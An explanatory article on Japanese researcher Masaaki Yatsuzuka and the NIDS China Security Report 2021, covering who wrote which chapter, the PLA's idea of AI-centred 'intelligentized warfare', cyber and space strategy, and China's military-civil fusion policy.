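# Masaaki Yatsuzuka and the NIDS China Security Report 2021 on China's military strategy

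## Who is Masaaki Yatsuzuka, and which parts of the 2021 report did he write?

Masaaki Yatsuzuka is a Japanese specialist on Chinese politics and diplomacy at the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research and education institute of Japan's Ministry of Defense. He was the lead author of *NIDS China Security Report 2021: China's Military Strategy in the New Era*, which NIDS (2020) published in Japanese, English and Chinese. The report covers China's effort to put new science and technology to military use, above all in cyberspace, in outer space and through closer ties between the armed forces and civilian industry. A recurring theme is the Chinese idea of "intelligentized warfare", the form of war that Chinese strategists expect next, with artificial intelligence (AI) at its centre.

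Four researchers wrote the 2021 report, and Yatsuzuka did not write the chapter with the longest account of intelligentized warfare. Anyone who cites the report for his opinion on the subject may be citing a colleague's.

### The institute and its series on China

NIDS opened in August 1952 as a training institute under the National Safety Agency, a forerunner of today's Ministry of Defense, and took its current Japanese name in 1985, according to NIDS (2026). It has about 90 researchers, who work on security policy, international affairs and military history. The institute teaches senior officers and officials and keeps the country's main archive of pre-war military documents.

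The institute issued the first China Security Report in March 2011. It already had an annual survey of the region, the *East Asian Strategic Review*, so each edition of the new series examines a single theme over the medium to long term. A few specialists on China and Taiwan wrote the early editions, which dealt with Chinese diplomacy, maritime policy and the modernisation of the armed forces. From the seventh edition, the series turned to China's relations with other countries and regions, and experts from elsewhere in the institute helped write it. The 2021 report was the eleventh edition. The Japanese version, *中国安全保障レポート2021* (2020), is dated 13 November 2020, and the English and Chinese versions are translations of it.

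NIDS says at the front of the 2021 report that the authors work from open sources in Japan and abroad and write solely from their own viewpoints, which are not the official view of the government, the ministry or NIDS. Rira Momma, then director of the institute's Regional Studies Department and editor-in-chief of the series, went further a year later in the preface to the next Japanese edition, *中国安全保障レポート2022*. He wrote that the institute's China researchers choose each theme after debating its scholarly value, and that the wishes of the government, the ministry or the institute's management do not drive the choice. Authors weigh comments from the editors, he added, but nobody changes the text against their will. These are the institute's own claims, and the researchers do work for the ministry, but the claims are specific enough that quoting the 2021 report as Japanese government policy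 would be a mistake.

The reliance on open sources has more effect on what the book can establish. Chinese speeches, textbooks and military newspapers are good evidence of how Chinese officers think about future war, but much weaker evidence of what their units can do. Such sources can also be hard to interpret because some of their definitions are vague. Yasuyuki Sugiura, who wrote the 2022 edition, deliberately kept that vagueness in his translations because he believes the Chinese military uses it to stay flexible in practice.

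### The PLA and the goal of "world-class forces"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) includes China's navy, air force and missile forces as well as its army. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state. *NIDS China Security Report 2023*, by Yamaguchi, Yatsuzuka and Momma, describes it as a force that follows the Party's command and regards protecting the Party's rule as its most important role.

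Yatsuzuka opens the 2021 report with the goal that Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, set for the PLA in October 2017. Xi told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should become "world-class forces" by the middle of this century. Yatsuzuka takes this to mean "a military power commensurate with the United States". Xi's phrase mentions no rival, so the comparison is Yatsuzuka's interpretation, and much of the report's argument depends on it. By that standard, the PLA is behind and needs a way to catch up other than matching American forces ship for ship. Yatsuzuka finds one in the same speech, where Xi called technology "the core combat capability". He tentatively infers that Xi sees science and technology as the key to overturning the PLA's inferiority.

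He also presents Xi's reorganisation of the PLA as a means to the same end. Between late 2015 and 2016, Xi abolished the four general departments that had run the PLA, replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands, and created new bodies such as the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare until its dissolution in 2024. Sugiura sees the main purpose of these reforms more narrowly, as making the services fight together under one command. The two accounts are compatible, but Sugiura's better explains why the reorganisation dealt much more with command arrangements than with technology.

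The other document Yatsuzuka relies on is the Chinese government's defence white paper of July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, whose title is echoed in the subtitle of the 2021 report. According to the white paper, armed forces are quickly taking up new technologies, including AI, cloud computing, big data, the internet of things and quantum information. It describes war as already moving towards "informationized" warfare (NIDS writes "informatized"), in which networked forces fight each other and control of information decides the outcome. It describes "intelligent warfare", the official English term for what NIDS calls "intelligentized warfare", as only "on the horizon". In the same month, the PLA announced a new strategic guideline meant to adapt the force to these changes.

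### Yatsuzuka's career

Masaaki Yatsuzuka studied Chinese politics before turning to China's military strategy. According to his NIDS profile, he earned a first degree in policy management from Keio University in 2008 and a master's from Keio's graduate school of law in 2011, and was a visiting student at Peking University in between. He worked as a researcher at the Japanese consulate general in Hong Kong from 2013 to 2015 and joined NIDS in 2016.

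In 2018 and 2019, shortly before he led the 2021 report, he was a deputy director in the International Policy Division of the ministry's Bureau of Defense Policy. This experience inside the ministry is relevant to the institute's statements about independence. He became a senior research fellow in 2021 and spent 2022–2023 as a visiting fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. There he wrote short articles in English on China's technological ambitions, Xi's push for military "intelligentisation", and the military use of weather balloons.

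His interest in the technological side of the PLA predates the 2021 report. NIDS lists an early commentary by him on how China understands cybersecurity, and in October 2019, three months after the white paper appeared, he published another, *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*. The subtitle of his January 2022 journal article, "The Politics on China's Military Strategy", fairly describes his approach. He has also written on China in the Middle East and on Chinese foreign aid in the 1970s, and nothing in his listed training or publications suggests a background in computing or engineering. His judgements about Chinese institutions and intentions therefore deserve more weight than any he makes about what a technology can do.

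Yatsuzuka is still at NIDS. In April, NIDS (2026) listed him in its China Division, with Chinese politics, Chinese diplomacy and the international relations of East Asia as his fields. The Japanese staff list of 3 August, NIDS's *防衛研究所所属研究者専門分野一覧* (2026), lists him in the same division and in a second post in the Policy Simulation Division. In April 2026 the institute turned its theory department into a Department of Advanced Domain Studies, with divisions for space, cyber security, and defence industry and technology. These subjects are close to those of the 2021 report, but Yatsuzuka has remained in the China Division.

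### Who wrote which chapter

Momma's preface to the 2021 report assigns the parts as follows.

| Part of the 2021 report | First page | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | Masaaki Yatsuzuka |
| Chapter 1: China's Preparations for Informatized Warfare | 6 | Rira Momma |
| Chapter 2: China's Cyber Strategy | 26 | Masaaki Yatsuzuka |
| Chapter 3: China's Military Use of Space | 44 | Yasuhito Fukushima |
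| Chapter 4: China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy | 62 | Masaaki Yatsuzuka and Hiroshi Iwamoto |
| Conclusions | 84 | Masaaki Yatsuzuka |

By page count, Yatsuzuka wrote a little over a quarter of the main text alone and about another quarter with Iwamoto. Their shared chapter covers military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of joining military and civilian technology, industry and talent. The preface does not list which parts of that chapter each of them wrote, so its claims should be attributed to both. The preface also names no author for the summary at the front, which condenses all four chapters and is the part a hurried reader is most likely to quote.

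This division matters most for the treatment of intelligentized warfare. Momma's Chapter 1 follows Chinese strategy from Mao Zedong to Xi. It has a section on intelligentized warfare that begins on page 15 and runs for about five pages, followed by a column on how the older Chinese idea of "unrestricted warfare" fits with both informatized and intelligentized warfare. Yatsuzuka's Introduction gives the concept a single paragraph, made up largely of quotations from Chinese texts, and then cites the Strategic Support Force as the clearest example of the PLA preparing for such a war.

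Yatsuzuka decided, or at least explained, how the chapters fit together. In the Introduction, he asks where the PLA's use of advanced technology belongs in Chinese strategy and how it will affect international security. He leaves the first question mainly to Chapter 1 and calls the chapters on cyber operations, space and military-civil fusion "case studies". His own chapters therefore build on Momma's account of the strategy, and his Conclusions had to draw on it. He is unlikely to disagree with it seriously, but he didn't write it, and NIDS stresses that its researchers write as individuals.

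The label "lead author" is confusing here because Momma, who headed the Regional Studies Department, was the book's editor-in-chief and wrote its first chapter. Yatsuzuka sat on the editorial team under him. The cover of the Japanese edition carries only the institute's name, so readers have to check the preface or the opening page of a chapter to find out who wrote it. The library catalogue of Malaysia's national defence university lists the entire book under "Yatsuzuka, Masaaki, et al." This is normal library practice, but a scholar who copies the entry into a footnote citing page 16 would credit Yatsuzuka with text that Momma wrote.

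The 2019 commentary and the 2022 article carry only Yatsuzuka's name, so they are better evidence of his own views on intelligentized warfare than the 2021 report is.

### His part in other editions

Yatsuzuka first appears in the series in the 2018 edition, which covers relations between China and the United States and was published by NIDS in February 2018. He wrote a three-page section on the two countries' dealings over cyberspace, a topic that Chapter 2 of the 2021 report returns to in its closing pages. NIDS lists no contribution by him to the 2017, 2019 or 2020 editions.

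Yatsuzuka did not write any of the 2022 edition, but he edited its Chinese version. *NIDS China Security Report 2022* examined how well the PLA's services can fight together, and Sugiura wrote it, becoming the first person to write an edition alone. Yatsuzuka returned as an author for the 2023 edition, again with Momma and also with Shinji Yamaguchi, another China specialist at NIDS. It covered the "cognitive domain", meaning the perceptions, judgement and will of leaders and publics as a place where war is fought, and "gray zone" situations, in which a state applies pressure short of open war. Yatsuzuka wrote all of the third chapter except one subsection, which the report credits to Yamaguchi.

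NIDS does not name Yatsuzuka as an author or editor of *NIDS China Security Report 2024* (Iida, Arakaki and Hasegawa, 2023), which covers China, Russia and the United States. He led the next edition, *NIDS China Security Report 2025* (Yatsuzuka, Nishino and colleagues, 2024), and wrote its introduction, first chapter and conclusions. It covers China's relations with the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. The institute's English profile of him stops in February 2023 and so omits this edition, but the Chinese version of the report, *中国安全战略报告2025* (2024), gives him a title that means both editor and author. He had no part in *NIDS China Security Report 2026* (Masuda, Yamazoe and Asami, 2025), which covers China, Russia and North Korea and is the latest edition in NIDS's list. Of the two editions he has led, only the 2021 report deals with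 military technology.

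## What did he and his co-authors say intelligentized warfare is?

Yatsuzuka first addressed this question in NIDS Commentary No. 105, his 2019 commentary on the white paper. In 2015 the Chinese government wrote that war was "accelerating its evolution to informationization". In 2019 it added that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Yatsuzuka took the new phrase to mean that the PLA had reached "a certain level of consensus" on preparing for such a war.

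This reading draws a lot from one phrase, and Yatsuzuka hedged it. He could not tell how the PLA distinguished intelligentized warfare from informatized warfare, or how far officers had got in working out a response. The term "intelligentized warfare" had appeared in Chinese papers and newspapers only since about 2017. He also described China as a follower of the United States and Russia. The PLA's own newspaper cited a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian military robotics plan when it urged faster work. The PLA keeps its military strategic guideline secret, so Yatsuzuka had to date the latest one from a new expression that began to appear in the same newspaper around January 2019.

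His Introduction to the 2021 report defines intelligentized warfare more fully, as integrated warfare on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the cognitive domain. It is fought with "intelligent weaponry and equipment and their associated operation methods", and an internet-of-things information system connects everything. This definition comes from Li Minghai, an associate professor at the PLA's National Defense University, who published it in the PLA's newspaper in November 2018. A reader could easily take it for the government's, because it comes straight after a quotation from the white paper. Yatsuzuka named Li in the commentary, and Momma names him in Chapter 1, but the Introduction gives only the newspaper and the date, in an endnote. Koichiro Takagi reports in *New Tech, New Concepts* that the Chinese government has provided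 no official definition.

Li's definition does little to distinguish intelligentized warfare from informatized warfare. Momma quotes a 2011 PLA glossary that defines informatized warfare as war fought with "informationized" weapons and matching methods, using networked information systems, in the same seven domains as Li's definition. Li changes the adjective and refers to a newer kind of network, but neither definition mentions AI.

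### Five doctrines and one strategy

In his chapter of the NIDS report, Momma explains intelligentized warfare through its history. He writes that each Chinese leader since Mao has prepared the PLA for a different form of war, usually after observing a war fought by others.

| Leader | Form of war the PLA prepared for | What changed its thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong | People's war, a long struggle that wears down a stronger invader | Weakness against Japan, and later the fear of a "final" nuclear war |
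| Deng Xiaoping | Local wars under modern conditions (1985) | Deng's forecast that a world war was unlikely for a long time |
| Jiang Zemin | Local wars under high-tech conditions (1993) | The American-led defeat of Iraq in 1991 |
| Hu Jintao | Local wars under the conditions of informatization (2004) | The wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq |
| Xi Jinping | Informatized warfare, with intelligentized warfare to follow | Dependence on networks and satellites, and advances in AI |

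The PLA's strategy kept the name "active defense" throughout, but its meaning changed. In 1936 Mao defined it as drawing the enemy deep into Communist territory, waiting until its supplies ran short and then counterattacking. In 1955 he declared that China "never strikes first". Drawing the enemy in suited a movement based in farming areas. By Deng's time China had growing industrial areas along the coast, and an army that waited for an invader to come inland would have acted too late to save them. In late 1988 the PLA began to treat local war as a matter of strategy, not just of individual campaigns. Momma cites his NIDS colleague Makoto Saito, who argues that active defense then came to contain two conflicting ideas, striking only after the enemy has struck and striking first.

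Some of the evidence for this shift is thin. Momma relies on a senior officer's call for flexibility in small wars to infer that the PLA under Deng would accept a first strike. The 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, is stronger evidence. It states that pre-emptive attack had become more important and that offensive operations had a higher status than ever.

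Momma and Yatsuzuka differ on whether future wars will stay local. Momma notes that the word "local" drops out of the phrase "informatized warfare", and suggests that the PLA may doubt whether anyone can confine a war in cyberspace to one place. Yatsuzuka argues in the NIDS commentary that the Party will try to keep even an intelligentized war local, because its claim to rule depends on economic growth. The government still wrote of "informationized local wars" in 2015, under Xi, which supports Yatsuzuka's account of what the Party wants. Momma may still be right that such a war would be hard to confine.

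### Momma's account of the next war

For Momma, the main difference between the two kinds of war is how commanders make decisions. People make them in informatized warfare, while in intelligentized warfare AI and game theory help to work out what the enemy intends, within a command system that merges people and machines. He is inconsistent on the details. In the NIDS report he writes that machines will make command decisions, and in the next sentence that they will supply information to commanders. He also writes that informatized warfare aims mainly at physical targets, two pages after suggesting that many of its targets have no physical existence.

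He takes most of the specifics from Major General Wang Peng, vice chief of staff of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, who described five features of intelligentized warfare in a 2019 article. The most ambitious is a contest for "intelligence dominance", meaning superiority in the speed and quality of thought. One side might corrupt the other's sensors and data until its commanders can no longer form an accurate picture of the situation. Wang also applies this idea to "decapitation" operations, which are normally surprise raids by special forces on the enemy's leader. In his version, the aim is to "control the enemy's thought".

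This is the least credible item on the list, because Momma reports no method for doing it. Some PLA writers have proposed one. Takagi describes a scenario by Pang Hongliang, another PLA academic, in which tiny robots disguised as animals slip into the rooms of presidents and generals and threaten them or their families. Takagi takes the general idea seriously but compares it with the theory of Giulio Douhet, who predicted in the 1920s that terrified citizens would force their governments to end a war once bombers reached the capital. Takagi says no country in the Second World War surrendered for that reason.

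The rest of Wang's list is more practical. Weapons will scout, move, attack and defend by themselves. Forces in different domains will make up for each other's weaknesses. AI will help commanders because it doesn't tire, forget or lose its temper, and can process large amounts of data quickly. People will keep control of AI weapons by directing them completely, by letting them run by themselves and stepping in when necessary, or by programming them in advance to act freely within set limits on actions and targets.

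These arrangements leave people with very different amounts of control. An operator can intervene only with a working link to the weapon and enough time to notice a mistake. If limits are programmed in advance, the last human decision may come before the fighting starts, and the outcome then depends on whether the weapon recognises a permitted target. Momma describes the scheme but does not discuss how it might fail.

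As evidence of Chinese progress, Momma cites two demonstrations by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. It showed a swarm of 67 drones at the Zhuhai air show in 2016. A year later it launched 119 small fixed-wing drones by catapult, and they flew in formation, split up to cover several targets and regrouped. He argues that cheap drones in such numbers could overwhelm expensive defences. But a manufacturer's tests show only that the drones can coordinate when nobody is jamming or shooting at them. Momma also observes that the PLA kept developing aircraft carriers, bombers and missiles, so it evidently still expected to win by destroying things.

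### Striking first, and drones near Japan

In his Conclusions to the NIDS report, Yatsuzuka writes that longer-range precision weapons and faster operations have made striking first more valuable. He expects both trends to continue in intelligentized warfare, and so expects active defense to become more offensive. This is reasonable if speed decides such wars, but drone swarms could have the opposite effect, because a force that can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one. His NIDS colleague Masafumi Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, quotes Chinese writers who value a swarm because it can lose many of its drones and still complete its mission.

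Yatsuzuka is clearest about danger when he discusses drone flights near Japan. In May 2017 a small Chinese drone flew over territorial waters around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. In April 2018 an aircraft that appeared to be a Chinese reconnaissance drone spent several hours in Japan's air defence identification zone north of the islands. Japan scrambled fighters both times. Yatsuzuka wrote in the NIDS commentary that this "may be the intelligent warfare on the horizon". That stretches the term, since nothing in his account suggests that AI was flying either aircraft, and he then discusses AI control as a future possibility.

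He is more convincing on why such flights are risky. The two sides have unequal equipment and poor communication, Japan bears the burden of responding, and an incident could develop in ways nobody planned. If AI replaced remote control, he wrote, the situation would become more complicated "both politically and legally". He didn't explain the legal difficulty, but presumably it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for a manoeuvre that no person had ordered. In the 2021 report he repeats the warning about misunderstanding and says that AI would complicate responses on the spot, but doesn't mention legal complications.

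He also found a reason the PLA might want AI in these waters. China asserts its maritime claims with navy ships, coast guard vessels and maritime militia, but coordinates them badly. Officers at a PLA academy for border and coastal defence proposed AI as a remedy, expecting it to reduce the number of people on routine patrols, handle sudden events accurately and ease public pressure at home and abroad. Yatsuzuka worries that AI could instead mishandle sudden events.

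In all these scenarios the AI works as its owners intend. Neither the commentary nor Yatsuzuka's Introduction and Conclusions to the 2021 report addresses the possibility that an AI system might misidentify a target, act outside its orders or be misled by planted data. He does discuss one technical weakness, which is that an enemy could attack the PLA's networks and satellites. He could have found more in Chinese sources. Iida cites articles in the PLA's newspaper from March, April and October 2019 in which writers warned that algorithms might cope badly with the unexpected or be misled by an enemy's false information. Others worried that leaders would go to war more readily if machines took the casualties. The failure to consider AI error is the most serious gap in Yatsuzuka's treatment, because such an error near the Senkakus could cause the sort of incident he feared.

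### Which decisions would go to AI?

Iida's article, first published in Japanese in October 2020, a month before the 2021 report, is a better guide to the question of command. He found a detailed proposal by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who divide decisions into three levels.

At the tactical level, they would let AI choose targets and authorise attacks, particularly in air, missile and network defence, where people react too slowly. At the campaign level, AI could take over some of the work of planning operations, assigning tasks and allocating resources. At the strategic level, people would decide when to start and stop fighting and would control any weapon that could cause mass casualties, with AI only assisting them, however good it became.

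Yuan's group makes exceptions at the tactical level, saying people should command directly in politically sensitive cases and complex surroundings. A drone near the Senkakus would surely count as politically sensitive. But someone has to recognise a sensitive case in time, and the argument for handing tactical decisions to machines was that people are too slow.

Other PLA writers disagree with this division. Li Minghai imagines that neural networks could eventually make strategic decisions without human involvement. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's armoured forces academy, argues that people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Iida concludes that most writers want people to make the final decisions at the highest level, but that the PLA has reached no consensus. It hadn't settled on a Chinese term for shared decision-making between people and AI.

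Iida and Yatsuzuka also disagree about how far the PLA had prepared. Yatsuzuka called the Strategic Support Force a "clear-cut example" of building for intelligentized warfare. Iida saw no sign of specific preparations such as new units or weapons deployments, and thought the PLA was concentrating on informatized local wars for the time being. Iida has the better case, because Yatsuzuka himself wrote that the term came into use around 2017, more than a year after the PLA created that force.

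### Officers' articles and official policy

Yatsuzuka continued to write about the subject. NIDS lists his December 2020 article for the magazine *ThinkChina*, "Can the PLA succeed in its smart warfare transformation?", and the January 2022 article on the politics of China's strategy, published in the institute's journal. The China Security Report 2023 discussed the cognitive domain, a part of Li's definition that the 2021 report had covered mainly through Wang Peng's speculations.

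In October 2022 he opened *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation*, in The Strategist, by explaining that to read a congress report one picks out the key words and compares them with the Party's earlier usage. He had read the white paper the same way in 2019, and his inference from it has held up well. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the commission that runs the PLA, stated a new formula in which mechanisation is the base, informatization leads and intelligentization sets the direction (translated in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*). A paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Defense notes that Xi added intelligentization to the other two at the 2022 congress, and concludes that it had become part of national defence policy. Xi had already called for an "intelligent military" in 2017, but the 2022 congress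 gave the idea a higher status.

Official wording shows that the leadership has approved a goal. The detail in Momma's chapter and Iida's article comes from individual officers and academics, whose standing is much less certain. Takagi warns that foreigners often mistake such writing for policy. His example is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two air force colonels that China never adopted as strategy, though its English edition was subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. Yet he also says that Xi has "officially adopted" the theory that Pang had been working on. The white paper does contain a phrase that Pang helped to develop, but that falls far short of adopting his ideas about robots.

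The PLA's textbooks are more authoritative than articles. Peyton Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as a decisive change of doctrine. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* is more careful, saying that such books are not doctrine but that their authors probably had access to the secret guidelines. Mayer also points out that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not as a reason to give junior officers more freedom. That fits a Party army better than the prediction by one writer in Iida's survey that AI would make the vertical chain of command unworkable.

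Larger surveys don't remove the problem. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) used 52 Chinese articles, and RAND (2026) used more than 100 from journals with PLA ties, along with statements by senior officers. Reading more articles gives a more reliable picture of the debate, but the debate is about a subject Xi has endorsed. Iida found nobody who argued that AI would matter little, and an officer would need to be bold to publish that view. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) also used evidence from foreign sailors, airmen and soldiers who had encountered the PLA directly, which NIDS did not have because it worked from open sources.

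### What the PLA was using by 2026

Momma's expectation that unmanned systems would spread has come true. The Hudson Institute's *Can China Build World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence* records that PLA drones first entered the airspace south of Taiwan's air defence zone in September 2022 and had done so 70 times by December. In August 2026 the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online reported that drones were gradually moving to the front of Chinese operations and the missile force was using them to find targets. State media has a strong incentive to flatter the PLA, but others can easily observe drones near Taiwan. Neither these drones nor the flights near the Senkakus show that AI is making the decisions.

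The evidence on AI itself is more recent and less direct. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that the PLA was using language models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, in cyber training. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees cited procurement records showing that the military sought servers to run such models for a command system. They also described exercises in "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", work on software and AI agents on isolated networks, and medical record-keeping. The committees want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, and procurement notices show what a unit wanted to buy but not how well it worked. Still, the records are evidence of activity on AI in command, which neither Momma nor Yatsuzuka had.

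It also suggests that command is a growing part of the effort. Meia Nouwens, in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), describes a move from AI in weapons towards a "battle brain". Momma expected something close to this, although he had no reason in 2020 to foresee the commercial models the PLA now wants. Buying servers to run language models for command is still far from having AI direct a battle, and Xi's words imply as much. He told the Politburo on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", K. J. M. Varma reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026).

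## How did he think China would compete with the United States in technology?

Yatsuzuka did not expect China to match the United States in overall military power for decades. In his Conclusions to the NIDS report, he predicted that in the meantime the PLA would try to get ahead in a few newer fields, especially cyberspace and outer space, where "partial superiority" would be enough to deter the Americans. The PLA calls this "overtaking at the bend", a racing metaphor for passing on a corner when you can't win on the straight.

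American forces rely on networks and satellites to find targets, navigate and pass orders. If the PLA could disrupt these systems, the United States would lose more by intervening in a local war and might decide to stay out. A war over Taiwan is the obvious example, though Yatsuzuka does not name a specific war in the Conclusions. Deterring the United States in this way is much easier than defeating it, and so a more plausible goal.

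But the advantage may not last, because a threat to networks works best for the side that needs them less. As the PLA modernises, it is steadily coming to rely on the same kinds of systems, and Yatsuzuka warns that this makes China vulnerable too. In the chapter on space, Fukushima asks whether the PLA would really destroy American satellites when the debris could hit its own.

### Information dominance and the Strategic Support Force

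Yatsuzuka builds Chapter 2 around "information dominance", which means gathering, using and protecting information better than the enemy while preventing the enemy from doing the same. Qi Shiquan, a PLA general, divides it into control of the electromagnetic spectrum, computer networks and people's minds. PLA writers noticed that social media had shaped opinion during the Arab Spring and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and concluded that the struggle over information also goes on in peacetime.

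The PLA set up the Strategic Support Force in late 2015 to pursue this dominance. Until then, one department of its General Staff spied on networks, another ran electronic attacks and a third defended the PLA's own systems. The new force took over all three jobs, along with satellite operations and, apparently, some propaganda work. Combining them makes sense because breaking into a network to spy on it is also much of the work of attacking it.

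Yatsuzuka had little hard information about the force, and his table of its leaders as of March 2020 lists the chief of staff as "unknown". But the 2019 white paper had added new tasks, such as testing new technology, which he took as a hint that the force's missions would keep expanding and that it would have a core role in intelligentized warfare. Momma suggested in Chapter 1 that the PLA might reorganise the force to support that kind of war.

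In April 2024 the PLA abolished the Strategic Support Force and divided its work among three smaller forces, for space, cyberspace and information support. Yatsuzuka was wrong to expect its role to grow. Momma was right that it might be reorganised, but he had imagined it taking on a new purpose rather than being broken up.

Analysts disagree about why it happened. Hung Tzu-chieh, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, suggested in 2024 that the force may have fallen short of what Xi wanted. In a NIDS commentary, Sugiura links the change to Xi's call for stronger capabilities in "emerging domains", though he finds the PLA's own explanations inadequate.

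Yatsuzuka was gloomier about the PLA's prospects in a January 2025 Japanese commentary for the Nakasone Peace Institute, which he signed as a senior researcher at NIDS. The commander of the Strategic Support Force, Ju Qiansheng, had disappeared from public view amid reports of a corruption inquiry, and Yatsuzuka inferred that if Ju was corrupt, corruption was probably widespread in the force. He also pointed out that none of the three new forces had clearly inherited the job of testing new technology, so each service might develop AI separately, with systems that don't work together. The new forces' commanders also rank below those of the army, navy, air force and rocket force, which weakens them in arguments over money.

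The loss of rank is his best evidence because it depends least on rumour. It is also hard to reconcile with Sugiura's explanation, unless the new forces regain some of the lost influence by being directly under the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA.

### Cyber operations in peace and war

Yatsuzuka warns that it is hard to establish who carried out a cyber attack and that states keep their cyber abilities secret, so he bases his account of how the PLA would fight in cyberspace on PLA textbooks and earlier research. He is less careful near the end of the chapter, where he states as fact that China Telecom hijacked messages between the United States and its allies.

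The PLA's National Defense University divides cyber operations into deterrence, reconnaissance, attack, and defense. In peacetime, the PLA might probe foreign networks for weaknesses, feed them false data, and try to sway public opinion. When war begins, its first strike could be a cyber attack on the systems the enemy uses to watch the battlefield and command its forces. This fits the more offensive version of active defense that Yatsuzuka and Momma describe.

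The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", *weishe*, also covers compelling an opponent to do something. Zhang Shibo, president of the National Defense University, listed four ways to practise it in cyberspace: testing attack technology openly, revealing some weapons through the media, holding exercises, and disclosing attacks China has already carried out. Yatsuzuka doubts how well this would work, because cyber weapons depend on secrecy. Unlike displaying a missile in a parade, revealing how a cyber weapon works lets an enemy fix the vulnerability it exploits.

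PLA strategists also hope cyber attacks will keep a war small by settling it before much shooting starts. In 2013, strategists at the Academy of Military Science described cyber war as cheap, efficient and low-risk. Yatsuzuka cites analysts who think the PLA may treat cyber attacks that do no physical damage as defensive measures that don't escalate a war.

This is the most dangerous idea in the chapter, because American commanders who suddenly lost their communications could not know that China meant to limit the fighting, and might expect missiles next. Yatsuzuka notes that China may have its own threshold for what counts as an attack, but he doesn't examine what would happen if it differed from the American one.

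### The assassin's mace and China's weaknesses

"Assassin's mace" is a Chinese term for a weapon that lets a weaker side offset a stronger opponent's overall superiority. According to a biography of a former PLA leader, its leadership decided it urgently needed one after watching American and British strikes on Iraq in 1998 and NATO's campaign over Kosovo in 1999. In April 2016 Xi used the phrase for core cyber technology that China should acquire. Yatsuzuka found no public account of what the weapon would be.

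Yatsuzuka thought AI might help China gain an advantage over the United States. A research centre under the Central Military Commission expected mature AI to bring breakthroughs in both attack and defence. 360 Enterprise Security Group, a private Chinese company, proposed software that finds security holes automatically, so that its owner could act first. That proposal remains relevant, because the PLA exercises in "intelligent penetration" that two US congressional committees described in November 2026 appear to be the same kind of work. But such software also helps defenders find and repair holes, so it may not favour the weaker side for long.

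Simone Dossi, a scholar at the University of Milan whom Yatsuzuka cites, argues that China could not develop an assassin's mace without mastering core technologies such as operating systems. Yatsuzuka concluded that China had not mastered them. As late as 2018, foreign companies, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard, supplied over 98% of China's systems for backing up data and recovering it after a disaster. That market is narrow and perhaps extreme, but PLA experts already feared that American suppliers had hidden special software in their products.

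China was also short of cyber specialists. It trained 15,000 a year but needed 700,000 to 1.4 million in total. The PLA was losing some of its specialists to private companies.

### Military-civil fusion

In Chapter 4, Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto discuss military-civil fusion, China's main answer to these shortages. The term entered official use in 2005 under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015. Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto give two main reasons for it. Economic growth had slowed, so the PLA needed to get more from its budget, and civilians were developing much of the technology it wanted.

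AI suits the policy particularly well because civilian AI is easy to adapt for military use. A company that teaches a car to drive itself has done much of the work needed for a driverless army truck. The state news agency Xinhua included a driverless vehicle in its list of the policy's ten main achievements. Start-ups and research institutes outside the old defence industry often do such work, so the PLA needs a way to find them and buy from them.

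Xi has chaired a Party commission on military-civil fusion since January 2017. Its members include the vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the finance minister and the head of the state planning agency. Before that, a department inside one ministry had tried to coordinate the policy but lacked the authority.

The government also made it easier for private companies to enter the arms industry, which had required four permits. Reforms in 2015 and 2017 simplified the permits and opened more sensitive work to private firms. The number of private companies licensed to develop and produce weapons passed 1,000 by March 2016, up 127% since the five-year plan that ended in 2010. Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto partly credit the reforms for this increase, but most of that period came before the 2015 reform, and all of it came before the 2017 one.

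The report's evidence from China's first home-built aircraft carrier, the *Shandong*, has a bigger problem. A Party official at the shipbuilder said that 532 organisations had helped to build the ship or its main parts and that 412 of them, or 77%, were civilian. This "civil" group includes state-owned enterprises and research institutes as well as private companies, so the figure doesn't measure private participation. It also gives a paint supplier the same weight as an engine supplier.

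In a January 2025 commentary that he signed as a NIDS researcher, Yatsuzuka used better numbers from a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study covered contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. AI and automation accounted for 1.9% of the contracts. Private companies made up 60% of the suppliers of AI equipment and services, and state-owned defence companies 24.5%. No supplier won more than four contracts. These figures support the claim that fusion brought in new firms, at least for AI, although a count of suppliers doesn't show who received most of the money. The Strategic Support Force awarded the second-most AI contracts of any buyer, which is one reason he thought its abolition could slow the PLA down.

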